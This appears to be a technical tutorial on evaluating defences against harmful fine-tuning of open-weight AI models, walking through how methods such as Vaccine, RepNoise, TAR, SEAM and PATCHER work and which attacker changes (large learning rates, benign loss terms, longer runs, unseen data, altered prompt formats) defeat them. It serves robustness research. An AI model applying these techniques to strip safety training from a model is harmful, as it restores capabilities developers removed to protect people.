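# Adaptive attacks on defences against harmful fine-tuning: how to vary the optimiser, data, objective and pipeline

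## What a defence against harmful fine-tuning claims, and what makes an attack adaptive

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a released AI model do things its developer trained it to refuse, or regain capabilities its developer tried to remove. Open-weight models are the obvious target because anyone can download their weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output, and continue training. Since 2023, researchers have proposed ways to change a model before release so that harmful fine-tuning fails while ordinary use and benign fine-tuning still work. This is usually called immunisation.

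Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen such defences in *One Step to the Side* and found that the designers had mostly tested them against one fixed fine-tuning procedure. An adaptive attack is one chosen after studying the defence, as a real attacker would, to break the assumptions the defence rests on. Anyone who wants to know how much protection an immunised model offers has to run adaptive attacks on it or find out whether somebody else has.

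### How fine-tuning works, and why it can undo safety training

A developer trains a language model on examples, each of them a prompt with a wanted response. For each example the training software computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the wanted response a low probability. It then computes the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss rises or falls as that weight changes. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into new weights. In plain gradient descent the rule is

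$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If $\eta$ is too low the model hardly learns anything. If it is too high the steps overshoot and can wreck the model. Optimisers in common use, such as Adam, keep running averages of past gradients and scale the step for each weight separately, but they still go downhill on a loss that somebody chose.

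Fine-tuning is the same procedure, run on a finished model with far fewer examples. Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Where a layer multiplies its input by a large matrix $W$, the fine-tuned model multiplies it by $W + BA$. The thin matrices $B$ and $A$ hold far fewer numbers than $W$, so LoRA needs fewer computing resources. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that immunisation methods for image generators and language models typically assume an attacker who uses LoRA.

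Developers use fine-tuning to train refusals into a model, so a later user can train them out the same way. Zloczower and colleagues argue that this often takes little training because safety training mostly suppresses what a model will disclose and leaves the underlying ability in the weights. If so, some setting of the weights makes the model both harmful and competent, and the attacker only has to reach it.

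Jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals without any training, offer some support for this. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, attacked safeguarded open-weight models with well-known methods that need no fine-tuning, and raised the attack success rate (ASR) from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. ASR is the share of harmful test prompts that the attacked model answers harmfully, according to a stated judge. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a high ASR shows a model's willingness to answer more directly than it shows the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something harmful that it never knew, and the argument from suppression doesn't apply in that case.

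### What a defender promises

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) gives the usual statement of what immunisation should achieve. It assumes an attacker who minimises the loss on a harmful dataset, step by step, until the compute budget runs out. The defender picks a harm score $f$, such as the output of a toxicity classifier, and a threshold $\phi$, the most harm the defender will accept. The paper then sets four conditions that immunisation should meet.

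The central one is resistance, and it comes in two strengths. Under strong resistance the harm score of the immunised model $M^*$ never passes the threshold:

$$f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for every step } t \in T$$

Weak resistance allows the score to pass $\phi$ eventually, but only after more steps than the attacker's budget allows. Rosati and colleagues describe strong resistance as protection against an unlimited number of steps, which is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the attacker lacks the resources to train a model from scratch. With enough steps and data, an attacker could overwrite the released weights altogether. In practice, then, both claims hold only up to some attacker budget, and the size of that budget is the first thing to look for in a defence paper.

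*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) gives 500 fine-tuning steps as an example of a reasonable limit. It excludes attackers who would use a significant fraction of the pre-training compute, because they could train their own model without safeguards. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) claims only that the BECON method slows harmful fine-tuning, not that it prevents it.

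The next condition, stability, requires the immunised model to perform about as well as the original on harmless tasks. Without this condition, a defender could pass any test of resistance by ruining the model.

To generalise, a defence must hold against harmful examples the defender never saw. In the easier test, the attacker's examples come from the same domain as the defender's, such as toxic text. In the harder test, they come from a different domain, as when the defender immunises the model against toxic text and the attacker trains it on harmful question answering. Rosati and colleagues suggest a test in between, in which the defender leaves out one category of harm, such as animal abuse, and the attacker trains on that category.

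Finally, trainability means that a benign user can fine-tune the immunised model on a harmless task in about as many steps as the original would need. Rosati and colleagues call this optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected, but they still want it because benign users would otherwise have a reason to undo the defence. Li and colleagues list it as a requirement. The BECON evaluation, which measured general ability on four benchmarks and fine-tuned the model on three harmless tasks, found a clear trade-off between resistance and overall performance.

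### The attacker moves second

Any claim of resistance needs a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues describe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They say the evaluator should assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A secret built into published weights is not easy to replace, because nobody can recall the copies.

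The attack itself is a function. Zloczower and colleagues write the attacked weights as the output of a fine-tuning algorithm that takes the defended weights, a dataset, a loss, a learning rate and a number of steps. If the rest of the optimiser and the surrounding procedure go in as well, this becomes

$$\theta' = \mathcal{A}(\theta;\; o, d, \ell, p)$$

with $o$ for the optimisation settings, $d$ for the data, $\ell$ for the loss or reward, and $p$ for the pipeline, meaning everything around the training run. One full choice $c = (o, d, \ell, p)$ is an attack configuration. Let $H$ score how harmful the attacked model is while still being competent. The defender's problem is then

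$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta}\; \max_{c \in C}\; H\big(\mathcal{A}(\theta; c)\big)$$

where $\Theta$ contains the weight settings that keep the model useful and $C$ the configurations that the threat model allows. The order of the two operations matters a great deal. The defender commits to one set of weights and publishes it. The attacker then looks at those weights and picks the worst configuration for them.

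Nobody can compute the inner maximum, since that would mean trying every possible fine-tuning run. So defenders put a stand-in there, the simulated attacker: one configuration $c_0$, or a handful, that the defender assumes or actually runs while building the defence. What they end up minimising is $H(\mathcal{A}(\theta; c_0))$, and as long as $c_0$ belongs to $C$,

$$\max_{c \in C} H\big(\mathcal{A}(\theta; c)\big) \;\ge\; H\big(\mathcal{A}(\theta; c_0)\big).$$

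The harm score measured against the simulated attacker is only a lower bound on the worst case, so a low score doesn't rule out a more harmful attack. Forgetting this leads to a lot of false confidence. Trying more configurations can raise the bound but never lower it. Testing can therefore refute a claim of resistance, or make it more credible if a serious attempt fails to refute it, but it can't prove the claim.

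### Four things an attacker can change

The set $C$ is very large, so an evaluator needs a way to divide it up. Li and colleagues varied the harmful data, the adaptation strategy and the starting weights, while Zloczower and colleagues focused on the loss. These changes fall under four dimensions: optimiser, data, objective and pipeline. An attacker's control over each dimension depends on their kind of access.

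| Dimension | What it contains | Holder of open weights | Customer of a fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | The update rule, its settings, the number of steps, which parameters to train | Full control | Whatever settings the provider exposes |
| Data | The examples: their source, mixture, wording and number | Full control | Wide control, within the provider's filters |
| Objective | The loss or reward that the training optimises | Full control | The provider decides |
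| Pipeline | Software, prompt format, order of stages, changes to the weights before or after training | Full control | Very little |

The customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples and gets access to the resulting model, while the provider runs the training on its own machines and can screen the data and monitor the outputs. The provider loses these controls once the weights are public. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that attacks that modify weights or internal states apply only to open-weight models, and that people who run such a model themselves also avoid any filter on its inputs and outputs. A defence that holds up when only the data varies may be good enough for a service, but for someone who releases weights, that result covers only one row of the table.

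The simplest rule for separating the dimensions is to classify each change by what the attacker altered. Switching from LoRA to full-parameter training is an optimisation change. Rewording the training prompts is a data change, while altering the template that the software wraps around every prompt is a pipeline change.

One of the tests by Li and colleagues shows why the rule has to classify an attack by what the attacker changes rather than by the effect of the change. Before training, they multiplied some attention matrices of an image model by a constant and divided others by the same constant, so that the model's outputs did not change. A given LoRA update then acts more strongly through some matrices and more weakly through others. This resembles a change of step size, but the attacker edited the weights before the run, so the attack counts as a pipeline change.

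Changes to the data and changes to the objective are harder to separate. An attacker who wants to keep the model competent can change the objective by adding a second term to the loss, giving $\mathcal{L}_h + \lambda \mathcal{L}_c$, where $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the loss on harmful examples, $\mathcal{L}_c$ the loss on benign ones and $\lambda$ a weight. The attacker can also leave the loss alone and make a share $\alpha$ of the training file benign. The average loss is then $(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_h + \alpha\mathcal{L}_c$, which equals the first loss up to a constant factor, with $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. So a customer who controls only the training file can still change the effective objective. An evaluator should count these two changes as one idea, not as coverage of two dimensions.

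Some attacks, such as the jailbreaks of Kuo and colleagues, fall outside all four dimensions because they involve no fine-tuning. They matter to anyone deciding whether to release a model, but Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack counts as a break only within the threat model that the defender stated, and *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* explicitly excludes jailbreaks. A successful jailbreak shows that such a defence has limited practical use, but does not refute its claim to resist harmful fine-tuning.

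### Where adaptive testing came from

The practice of testing defences this way developed in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Attackers use gradients to find these too, but they adjust the pixels of an image rather than the model's weights.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. They found that seven relied on what they named obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence made the gradient missing, random or numerically useless. Attacks that follow the gradient then failed, even though the harmful inputs still existed. They worked out how each defence did this, approximated a usable gradient, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

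One of these cases looks a lot like immunisation, because the defenders trained against a simulated attacker. They encoded pixel values in discrete steps and trained the classifier against an attack of their own design. The classifier kept 80% accuracy against that attack but only 30% against one that Athalye and colleagues built for it. The defenders had solved the inner maximum badly, and their classifier ended up less robust than one given the same kind of training without the encoding, which kept roughly 50%.

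Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as random search succeeding where gradient attacks fail. Other researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not catch every case. Carlini and colleagues had included a long checklist in their own guidelines but warned readers not to follow it mindlessly. Two of their points also apply to fine-tuning. Running existing attacks at default settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned them against older defences. A defender who tests only with the attack used in training will also probably overestimate the defence's robustness.

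By 2020 nearly everyone who proposed a defence was testing it with what they called an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the published defences they examined, almost all of which came with an adaptive evaluation. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Defenders had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without asking how to change it for their own. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

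Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the field forgot much of this when it moved on to language models. They attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), choosing the method they thought most likely to work against each. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Two of the defences let through as little as 1% of a standard fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of the attacks that a search procedure had adapted to them.

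Some defences survive adaptive testing. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims for two of the nine they examined. One was plain adversarial training, in which the defender trains the classifier on strong adversarial examples. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it remains empirically robust, though it scales poorly with model size, loses accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not carry over to other threat models. The other was a close relative of adversarial training whose designers had claimed much less accuracy under attack.

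Work on adversarial robustness and work on harmful fine-tuning disagree about limiting an attacker's compute. Athalye and colleagues think it meaningless to restrict an attacker artificially to fewer than several thousand iterations, and Nasr and colleagues would not consider a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in a day. Yet many immunisation methods aim only for weak resistance, which means holding up against an attacker with a limited budget. Some limit seems fair for open weights, because the attacker doesn't have to keep changes small, as an attacker on an image classifier does, and compute is the main thing left to limit. But the limit should reflect what the attacker could do instead. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* makes roughly this argument for stopping short of the compute needed for pre-training, and five hundred steps is very far below that.

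### Adaptive, stronger, or merely different

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model. The term is often used more loosely for stronger attacks and routine variation. A stronger attack follows the same plan with more steps, more examples or a bigger machine. Routine variation changes settings that any user might change without thinking about the defence, such as the training software or the prompt format. Zloczower and colleagues also distinguish routine variation from adaptive attacks. They credit Qi and colleagues with showing that small changes of this sort can be enough to defeat some immunisation methods, and argue that a defence can pass such durability tests and still fail against someone who sets out to bypass it.

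The learning rate, for example, can serve all three purposes. Rosati and colleagues recommend sweeping it from a value too low for the model to learn anything to one high enough to ruin the model. This is routine variation, and any evaluation should include it. Running the best setting from the sweep for ten times as many steps gives a stronger attack.

Zloczower and colleagues reasoned that the defences they had surveyed control only a small region around the released weights. They therefore began with a very large learning rate to push the model out of that region, then quickly lowered it to let the model settle. The attack worked on all three models they had protected with SDD, a self-destruction defence, which is meant to make a model lose its general ability when someone fine-tunes it for harm. The attack was adaptive because it started from a guess about what the defence assumes.

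It helps to write that guess down before the run, stating what the defence assumes about the attacker, how the change violates that assumption, and that harm should therefore come back. In an early example, Rosati and colleagues suggest using Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives, against a defence whose guarantee depends on the attacker using gradient methods.

If an attack succeeds, it hardly matters which of the three kinds of attack it was, since even a changed prompt format can show that the defence is breakable. The distinction matters when attacks fail. If a defence survives a hundred routine variations, careless users are unlikely to undo it by accident. An evaluator gets some evidence about determined users when the defence also survives several attacks that each target a stated assumption.

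It also means that an adaptive attack does not stay adaptive. Zloczower and colleagues recommend testing every future defence against their main attack, which adds a benign term to the loss, as a minimum bar. That is a sensible minimum, but they used one version of the attack against every defence without tuning it to any of them. Once designers expect it, they will build defences against it, and it will become another fixed test like those Tramèr and colleagues saw defenders borrow from each other. An attack also stops being adaptive when an adaptive defender learns of it and rebuilds the defence. Under Athalye and colleagues' definition, the evaluator must then study the new version from scratch.

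## Reading a defence for its assumptions about the attacker

An evaluator looking for a defence's assumptions should start with the loss its designers minimised to build it. That loss simulates the attacker in a specific way, such as with one kind of fine-tuning run, one file of harmful examples, or a limit on how far training will move the model. A real attacker can depart from each of these choices, so the evaluator can vary each one.

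### Anchoring and self-destruction

Zloczower and colleagues write the attacker's goal, a model both harmful and competent, as two conditions on the attacked weights $\theta'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta') \le \tau_h \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{L}_c(\theta') \le \tau_c$$

As before, $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the loss on harmful examples and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss on benign ones. The thresholds $\tau_h$ and $\tau_c$ are the highest losses the attacker would accept. A defender only has to make one of the conditions fail, and the fifteen surveyed defences can be grouped by which condition they were designed to break.

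Twelve of the fifteen defences use anchoring. They shape the loss landscape around the released weights so that training on harmful examples makes little progress. The harmful gradient may be close to zero, point away from any harmful solution, or lead onto a plateau where the loss stays high for many steps. The remaining three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, use self-destruction, which lets the harmful loss fall but drives the benign loss up.

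These two strategies call for different attacks. An attacker facing anchoring has to find a way to move the weights in a useful direction, while one facing self-destruction can already move them and has to preserve the model's ability as they change.

Zloczower and colleagues also sort the defences into four templates by the form of the loss. All four start from an alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_c$, where $\mathcal{L}_s$ is low when the model refuses harmful prompts. They differ in how they use this loss and what they add to it.

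### Stability under a bounded change: Vaccine

One template trains the model to stay aligned when something disturbs it slightly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta) + \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the disturbance, $\Delta$ is the set of disturbances the defender considers, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The maximum selects the most damaging disturbance, and training then lowers the loss under that disturbance.

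Vaccine (2024) applies the disturbance to the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, so $\theta + \delta$ is only shorthand here. Harmful fine-tuning makes the activations drift. To prepare the model for this, Vaccine adds a damaging disturbance of limited size at every layer during safety training and trains the model to give the safe answer anyway. A later variant, T-Vaccine, adds the disturbance only at selected layers, mostly those where harmful examples produce large gradients.

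The attacker appears in this formula only as $\Delta$, so that is the part to examine. Vaccine's designers assume that fine-tuning won't push the activations further than their bound. An attacker who trains every weight, takes larger steps or trains for longer may well do so. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests such an attack by fine-tuning every weight of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples. The Vaccine version then gave harmful answers to 72.6% of the prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 56.0% for a version with ordinary safety training. This comparison comes from the designers of a rival defence, PATCHER, but the formula would lead one to expect the same result.

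### Removing harmful information: RepNoise

A defender can also try to destroy the material that harmful fine-tuning would build on:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) + \gamma\,R(\theta; D_h)$$

The minus sign means that training raises the harmful loss. The penalty $R$ is high when the model's activations on a harmful dataset $D_h$ still carry useful structure, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. Filtering harmful text out of the pretraining data has the same aim but happens before the model has learned anything.

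In RepNoise (2024), $R$ measures how far the activations on harmful inputs are from random Gaussian noise. RepNoise computes this separately for each layer using maximum mean discrepancy, a standard way to estimate from samples how different two distributions are. If the activations are close to noise, the gradient from a harmful example should carry little usable signal.

This formula has no term for the attacker, but the defence still assumes that $D_h$ resembles the attacker's examples and that the features stay scrambled once someone starts training again. An evaluator would therefore try harmful examples from categories the defender left out, and then longer training runs. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports an average ASR of 74.5% for RepNoise over five fine-tuning attacks, about the same as the 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The comparison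 is rough because the two defences were applied to different base models.

### Looking ahead to a simulated attack: TAR

Other defenders run an attack during training and put its result into the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_h)$$

The penalty $R$ now applies to the attacked weights and can be used for either strategy. If $R$ is high when the attacked model answers harmful prompts, the defence is an anchoring defence. CTRAP instead takes one simulated harmful step and trains the resulting model to output a fixed error token on ordinary dialogue, which makes it a self-destruction defence.

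*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced the anchoring defence TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Its designers begin with an ordinary safeguard that doesn't need to resist fine-tuning. They then repeat an outer loop for the defender, with an inner loop for the attacker inside it:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps.
2. At intervals along this run, compute a tamper-resistance loss on the copy, along with its gradient.
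3. Compute a second loss on harmless text. It also penalises the original model if its activations move away from those of the safeguarded model.
4. Add the gradients together with chosen weights, use them to update the original weights, and discard the copy.

In the last step, the designers compute the tamper-resistance gradient at the attacked weights $\theta + \delta$ but apply it to $\theta$. This approximation assumes that the displacement $\delta$ stays the same when $\theta$ changes. An exact gradient would require differentiating through the whole simulated attack.

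The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered. When the designers maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but it remained low at later steps. Maximising the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which pushes the model towards giving every token equal probability, kept the attacker's loss steadily high throughout. The designers used the entropy version to restrict hazardous knowledge, and for refusals they used a loss that is low when the attacked model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

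An evaluator of TAR would list the settings its designers fixed inside SimAttack, starting with the number of steps. TAR trains against 64-step attacks, but its designers tested it with attacks of 500 steps by default. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity averaged 35.2% over 26 attacks, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing, so the protection extended well past the simulated length. It was less dependable at 1,000 steps, where the outcome varied with the order of the training examples. It was also uneven against LoRA-style training and some learning rates that the inner loop had not covered.

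The kinds of attack in the inner loop also matter. One attacker fine-tuned first on harmless text and then on biosecurity text, which raised accuracy to 58.7% against a version of TAR that hadn't been trained against this sequence. After the designers added a 64-step version to the inner loop, 500-step versions of the attack reached only 29.7%. This is good evidence that defenders can patch a known weakness. But it also means that some of the 26 attacks in the average resemble attacks in TAR's training, so an evaluator should ask for the list of training attacks and look for attacks that aren't on it.

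### Coupling harm to loss of ability: SEAM

The last template needs no simulated attack. It ties harmful progress directly to damage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_h, D_c)$$

with $D_c$ a set of benign examples. SEAM (2025) does this through the gradients. Write $g_h$ for the gradient of the harmful loss and $g_c$ for the gradient of the benign loss. If an attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ down the harmful loss, the benign loss changes by approximately

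$$-\eta\, g_h \cdot g_c = -\eta\,\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. SEAM's designers train the model to make $\cos\varphi$ as low as possible. Once it is negative the whole expression is positive, so every step towards harm also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

The formula assumes that the attacker follows $g_h$ alone. An attacker who follows a mixture, $g_h + \lambda g_c$, can choose $\lambda$ so that a small step lowers both losses, unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so the objective is the obvious thing to vary. The learning rate is worth varying too, because the defence's loss couples the gradients only near the released weights, and they may not stay opposed after a large step.

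SDD, the defence that a large initial learning rate defeated, uses the same template with data instead of gradients. It trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, so that later harmful fine-tuning has to undo a behaviour tied to following instructions in general.

### PATCHER: a longer simulated attack at lower cost

Simulated attacks tend to be short because they are expensive. TAR needs a new one for every update of the defended weights. PATCHER's designers wanted many more attack steps, so they reuse each attack for a long time. Their algorithm goes as follows:

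1. Copy the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tune the copy on harmful examples for $T$ steps. Call the result $\theta_{\text{att}}$.
2. Compute the attack vector $\delta = \theta_{\text{att}} - \theta$, the total displacement of the weights.
3. Train $\theta$ on safe examples for $k$ steps, keeping $\delta$ fixed and minimising the defence loss below.
4. Start again from the new weights, for $M$ rounds in all.

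The defence loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts. The first term asks for safe behaviour after someone adds the attack vector to the weights, and the second for safe behaviour as released. The default weight is $w = 0.5$. Higher values gave more protection, but at $w = 1$ training became unstable and the model sometimes produced incoherent text.

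By default, $T = 300$, $k = 1{,}000$ and $M = 15$, giving 4,500 simulated attack steps and 15,000 defence steps. Running a new 300-step attack before each defence step would take 4.5 million attack steps. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* supports the design with a bound on the error in the defender's gradient, which tightens as the simulated attack gets closer in length to the real one.

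Reusing the attack vector weakens the defence, because the vector becomes outdated as the defended weights change. When the designers recomputed it every 200 steps, ASR on AdvBench after their standard attack was 8.8%, compared with 18.2% at the default of 1,000 steps. The published defence is therefore weaker than the method allows, and an evaluator who wants to judge the method rather than one model should also test a version that recomputes the attack vector more often.

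### Defences for image models

Defences for image generators make similar assumptions. Li and colleagues tested IMMA, MIMA and CLAMP on Stable Diffusion, mostly by trying to teach the protected model an artist's style.

IMMA starts from a model from which the developer has already tried to erase a concept. It simulates an attacker who teaches the concept back with LoRA or with DreamBooth, a technique for adding a new subject to an image model from a few pictures. It then adjusts the released weights so that this attacker's loss stays high. This look-ahead method is similar to TAR's.

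MIMA immunises a model against several concepts at once. When Li and colleagues raised the attacker's learning rate tenfold, the immunised model imitated the artists' styles more closely than the original model did after the same training, in all four groups of artists they tested.

CLAMP acts on the whole course of fine-tuning. It is designed to make harmful training contractive, which roughly means that successive updates draw the weights together instead of carrying them away to a harmful solution. This effect is meant to last for thousands of steps, and the same procedure applies to image classifiers and language models. Like CLAMP, defences that only slow convergence, such as BECON, depend on how the attacker optimises.

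### From assumptions to tests

The table lists the main assumption or assumptions behind each defence and the dimension an evaluator would vary to test it.

| Defence | What it assumes about the attacker | Dimension that tests the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Fine-tuning shifts the activations no further than the bound used in training | Optimisation: train all weights, take larger steps or more of them |
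| RepNoise | Harmful examples resemble those whose activations the defender scrambled | Data: use categories of harm that the defender left out |
| TAR | The attack resembles a 64-step run of a kind in the inner loop | Optimisation: longer runs, LoRA, other learning rates |
| TAR | The stages of training come in an order that the inner loop covered | Pipeline: add a stage or change the order |
| SEAM | The attacker minimises the harmful loss alone | Objective: add a benign term |
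| SEAM | The weights stay where the two gradients oppose each other | Optimisation: begin with large steps |
| PATCHER | The attack moves the weights much as 300 simulated steps do | Optimisation: train for longer |
| PATCHER | Harmful examples come from a source like the defender's | Data: use another source |
| PATCHER | The attacker wraps prompts in the same format as the defender | Pipeline: change the format |
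| IMMA | The attacker uses an expected method, learning rate and prompt | Optimisation: change the learning rate; data: reword the prompts |
| MIMA | The attacker uses the expected learning rate and prompts | Optimisation and data, as for IMMA |
| CLAMP | Training starts from the released weights, with steps small enough for contraction to hold | Pipeline: rescale the weights first; optimisation: raise the learning rate |

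None of the four templates has a symbol for the prompt format or the training software, so an evaluator has to look for pipeline assumptions in the code and experimental details. PATCHER, for instance, uses the same instruction format in its safety training and in the attacks that test it.

The row on PATCHER's attack length shows how to use the table. PATCHER simulates an attack of 300 steps by default, so its designers assume that a real attack will change the weights in much the same way. An attacker can violate that assumption by training for longer. If the protection depends on that assumption, harmful behaviour should return at some point beyond 300 steps.

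The designers' standard test already runs for 2,000 steps, and harmful behaviour mostly did not return. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 18.2%, against 56.0% for the model with ordinary safety training. A version trained against only 50 simulated steps gave little protection. Protection improved quickly as this number rose to 300, then levelled off.

But the test was easier than its step count suggests. The simulated attacker trains on 1,200 examples, four per step, all of them harmful. In the 2,000-step test, only 200 of the 1,000 training examples were harmful, and the rest were school mathematics. At four examples per step, the attacker in the test processed about 1,600 harmful examples, counting repeats. That is about a third more than in the simulated attack, although the test had nearly seven times as many steps.

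The designers report that PATCHER also withstands other step counts and shares of harmful data. To isolate the assumption that the attacker stops early, an evaluator would train on harmful examples alone, as the simulated attacker does, for 300 steps, 2,000 steps and longer, with a reference run at each length. If ASR approaches the reference as the runs get longer, the protection depended on that assumption. If ASR stays low, the evaluator can move on to another row.

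For PATCHER, the row on data looks more promising. Its designers suggest that their gains levelled off because the defender's examples differ from the attacker's, which longer simulated attacks cannot fix. Their results fit this explanation. The 18.2% is for an attacker whose harmful examples came from the same collection as the defender's. When the attacker used a different collection, Toxic-DPO, ASR on AdvBench rose to 71.4%, close to the 76.1% for ordinary safety training.

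### Where the taxonomy is uncertain

Some defences fit more than one template. AntiDote trains a second network to produce LoRA matrices that make the model as harmful as possible, and trains the model to stay safe with those matrices added. One version of the mapping by Zloczower and colleagues places it under look-ahead, and another places it under stability to bounded changes. Both fit, because the matrices are a simulated attack and also a worst case among low-rank changes. An evaluator who treats AntiDote as look-ahead would change how the attacker trains, while one who treats it as stability to bounded changes would naturally test full-parameter training, which isn't limited to low-rank changes. Running both tests is safer than trying to settle which classification is right.

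PATCHER is similar. It simulates an attack, but its loss has the $\theta + \delta$ form of a bounded-change defence, although it does not bound $\delta$.

The two strategies can also overlap. TAR counts as an anchoring defence, but its designers found that where it kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, accuracy on ordinary subjects was low too. This would look like self-destruction to an attacker, so adding a benign term to the attacker's loss is worth trying against TAR for the same reason as against SEAM.

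A template also gives only a prediction of where a defence is weak. Zloczower and colleagues argue that adding a benign term defeats defences built on any of the four templates, including RepNoise, TAR and SEAM. Their main experiments tested six other defences or close relatives: Booster, CTRAP, VAA, Vaccine, SDD and one released model with smoothed unlearning. RepNoise belongs to the template that removes harmful information, and none of the six does, so the prediction still needs to be tested on RepNoise.

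Even a tested prediction can hold more strongly on some models than on others. VAA is a bounded-change defence that gives extra weight to the safety examples a model forgets most easily. The attack raised its harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.7 on two Llama models. On Qwen3-8B the average rise was 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.29 over three runs, so the rise was less than 0.1 in at least one run.

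A successful attack also doesn't prove that the evaluator guessed the right assumption. Li and colleagues found that rewording the attacker's prompts weakened IMMA, which could be explained by the defender having trained with a single prompt. They then rebuilt the defence with five prompts. For Van Gogh's style, rewording still cut the protection from 20% to about 6.5%, the same level to which the original IMMA had fallen. Protection here means the reduction in similarity to the artist's work relative to the undefended model. The attack refuted the claim of resistance, but the single prompt was not the cause, or at least not the only one.

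## Defining success, reference runs and measures before the test

After picking an assumption to attack, an evaluator still has to decide what result would count as breaking the defence, and it is best to do so before the first training run. An ASR of 28% after an attack can look like a success for either the defender or the attacker, depending on what the undefended model scores. An evaluator who chooses the comparison after seeing the results can usually find one that supports the conclusion they want.

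### What to write down before training

The evaluator should establish the defender's claim first, because it determines what to measure. If a defender claims that harm will stay below a threshold, one run that passes the threshold within the budget refutes the claim. If the defender claims only to slow an attacker down, the evaluator has to measure harm at intervals and record the step at which it passes the threshold. Many defence papers instead report that their model does better after an attack than a model with ordinary safety training. This comparison needs a reference run, meaning the same attack on the undefended model. PATCHER's results on AdvBench support a comparative claim, but its ASR of 18.2% would refute a promise to keep ASR below 10%.

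The attacker's budget depends on the number of examples per step and the preparation before training, as well as the number of steps. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, a framework for testing open-weight models, fine-tune each model for 500 steps with eight examples per step, or 4,000 examples in all. PATCHER's standard test runs for four times as many steps but processes only twice as many examples. In an attack on language models, Li and colleagues searched 128,000 candidate strings of text before training began, and they gave the comparison attack the same number of random candidates.

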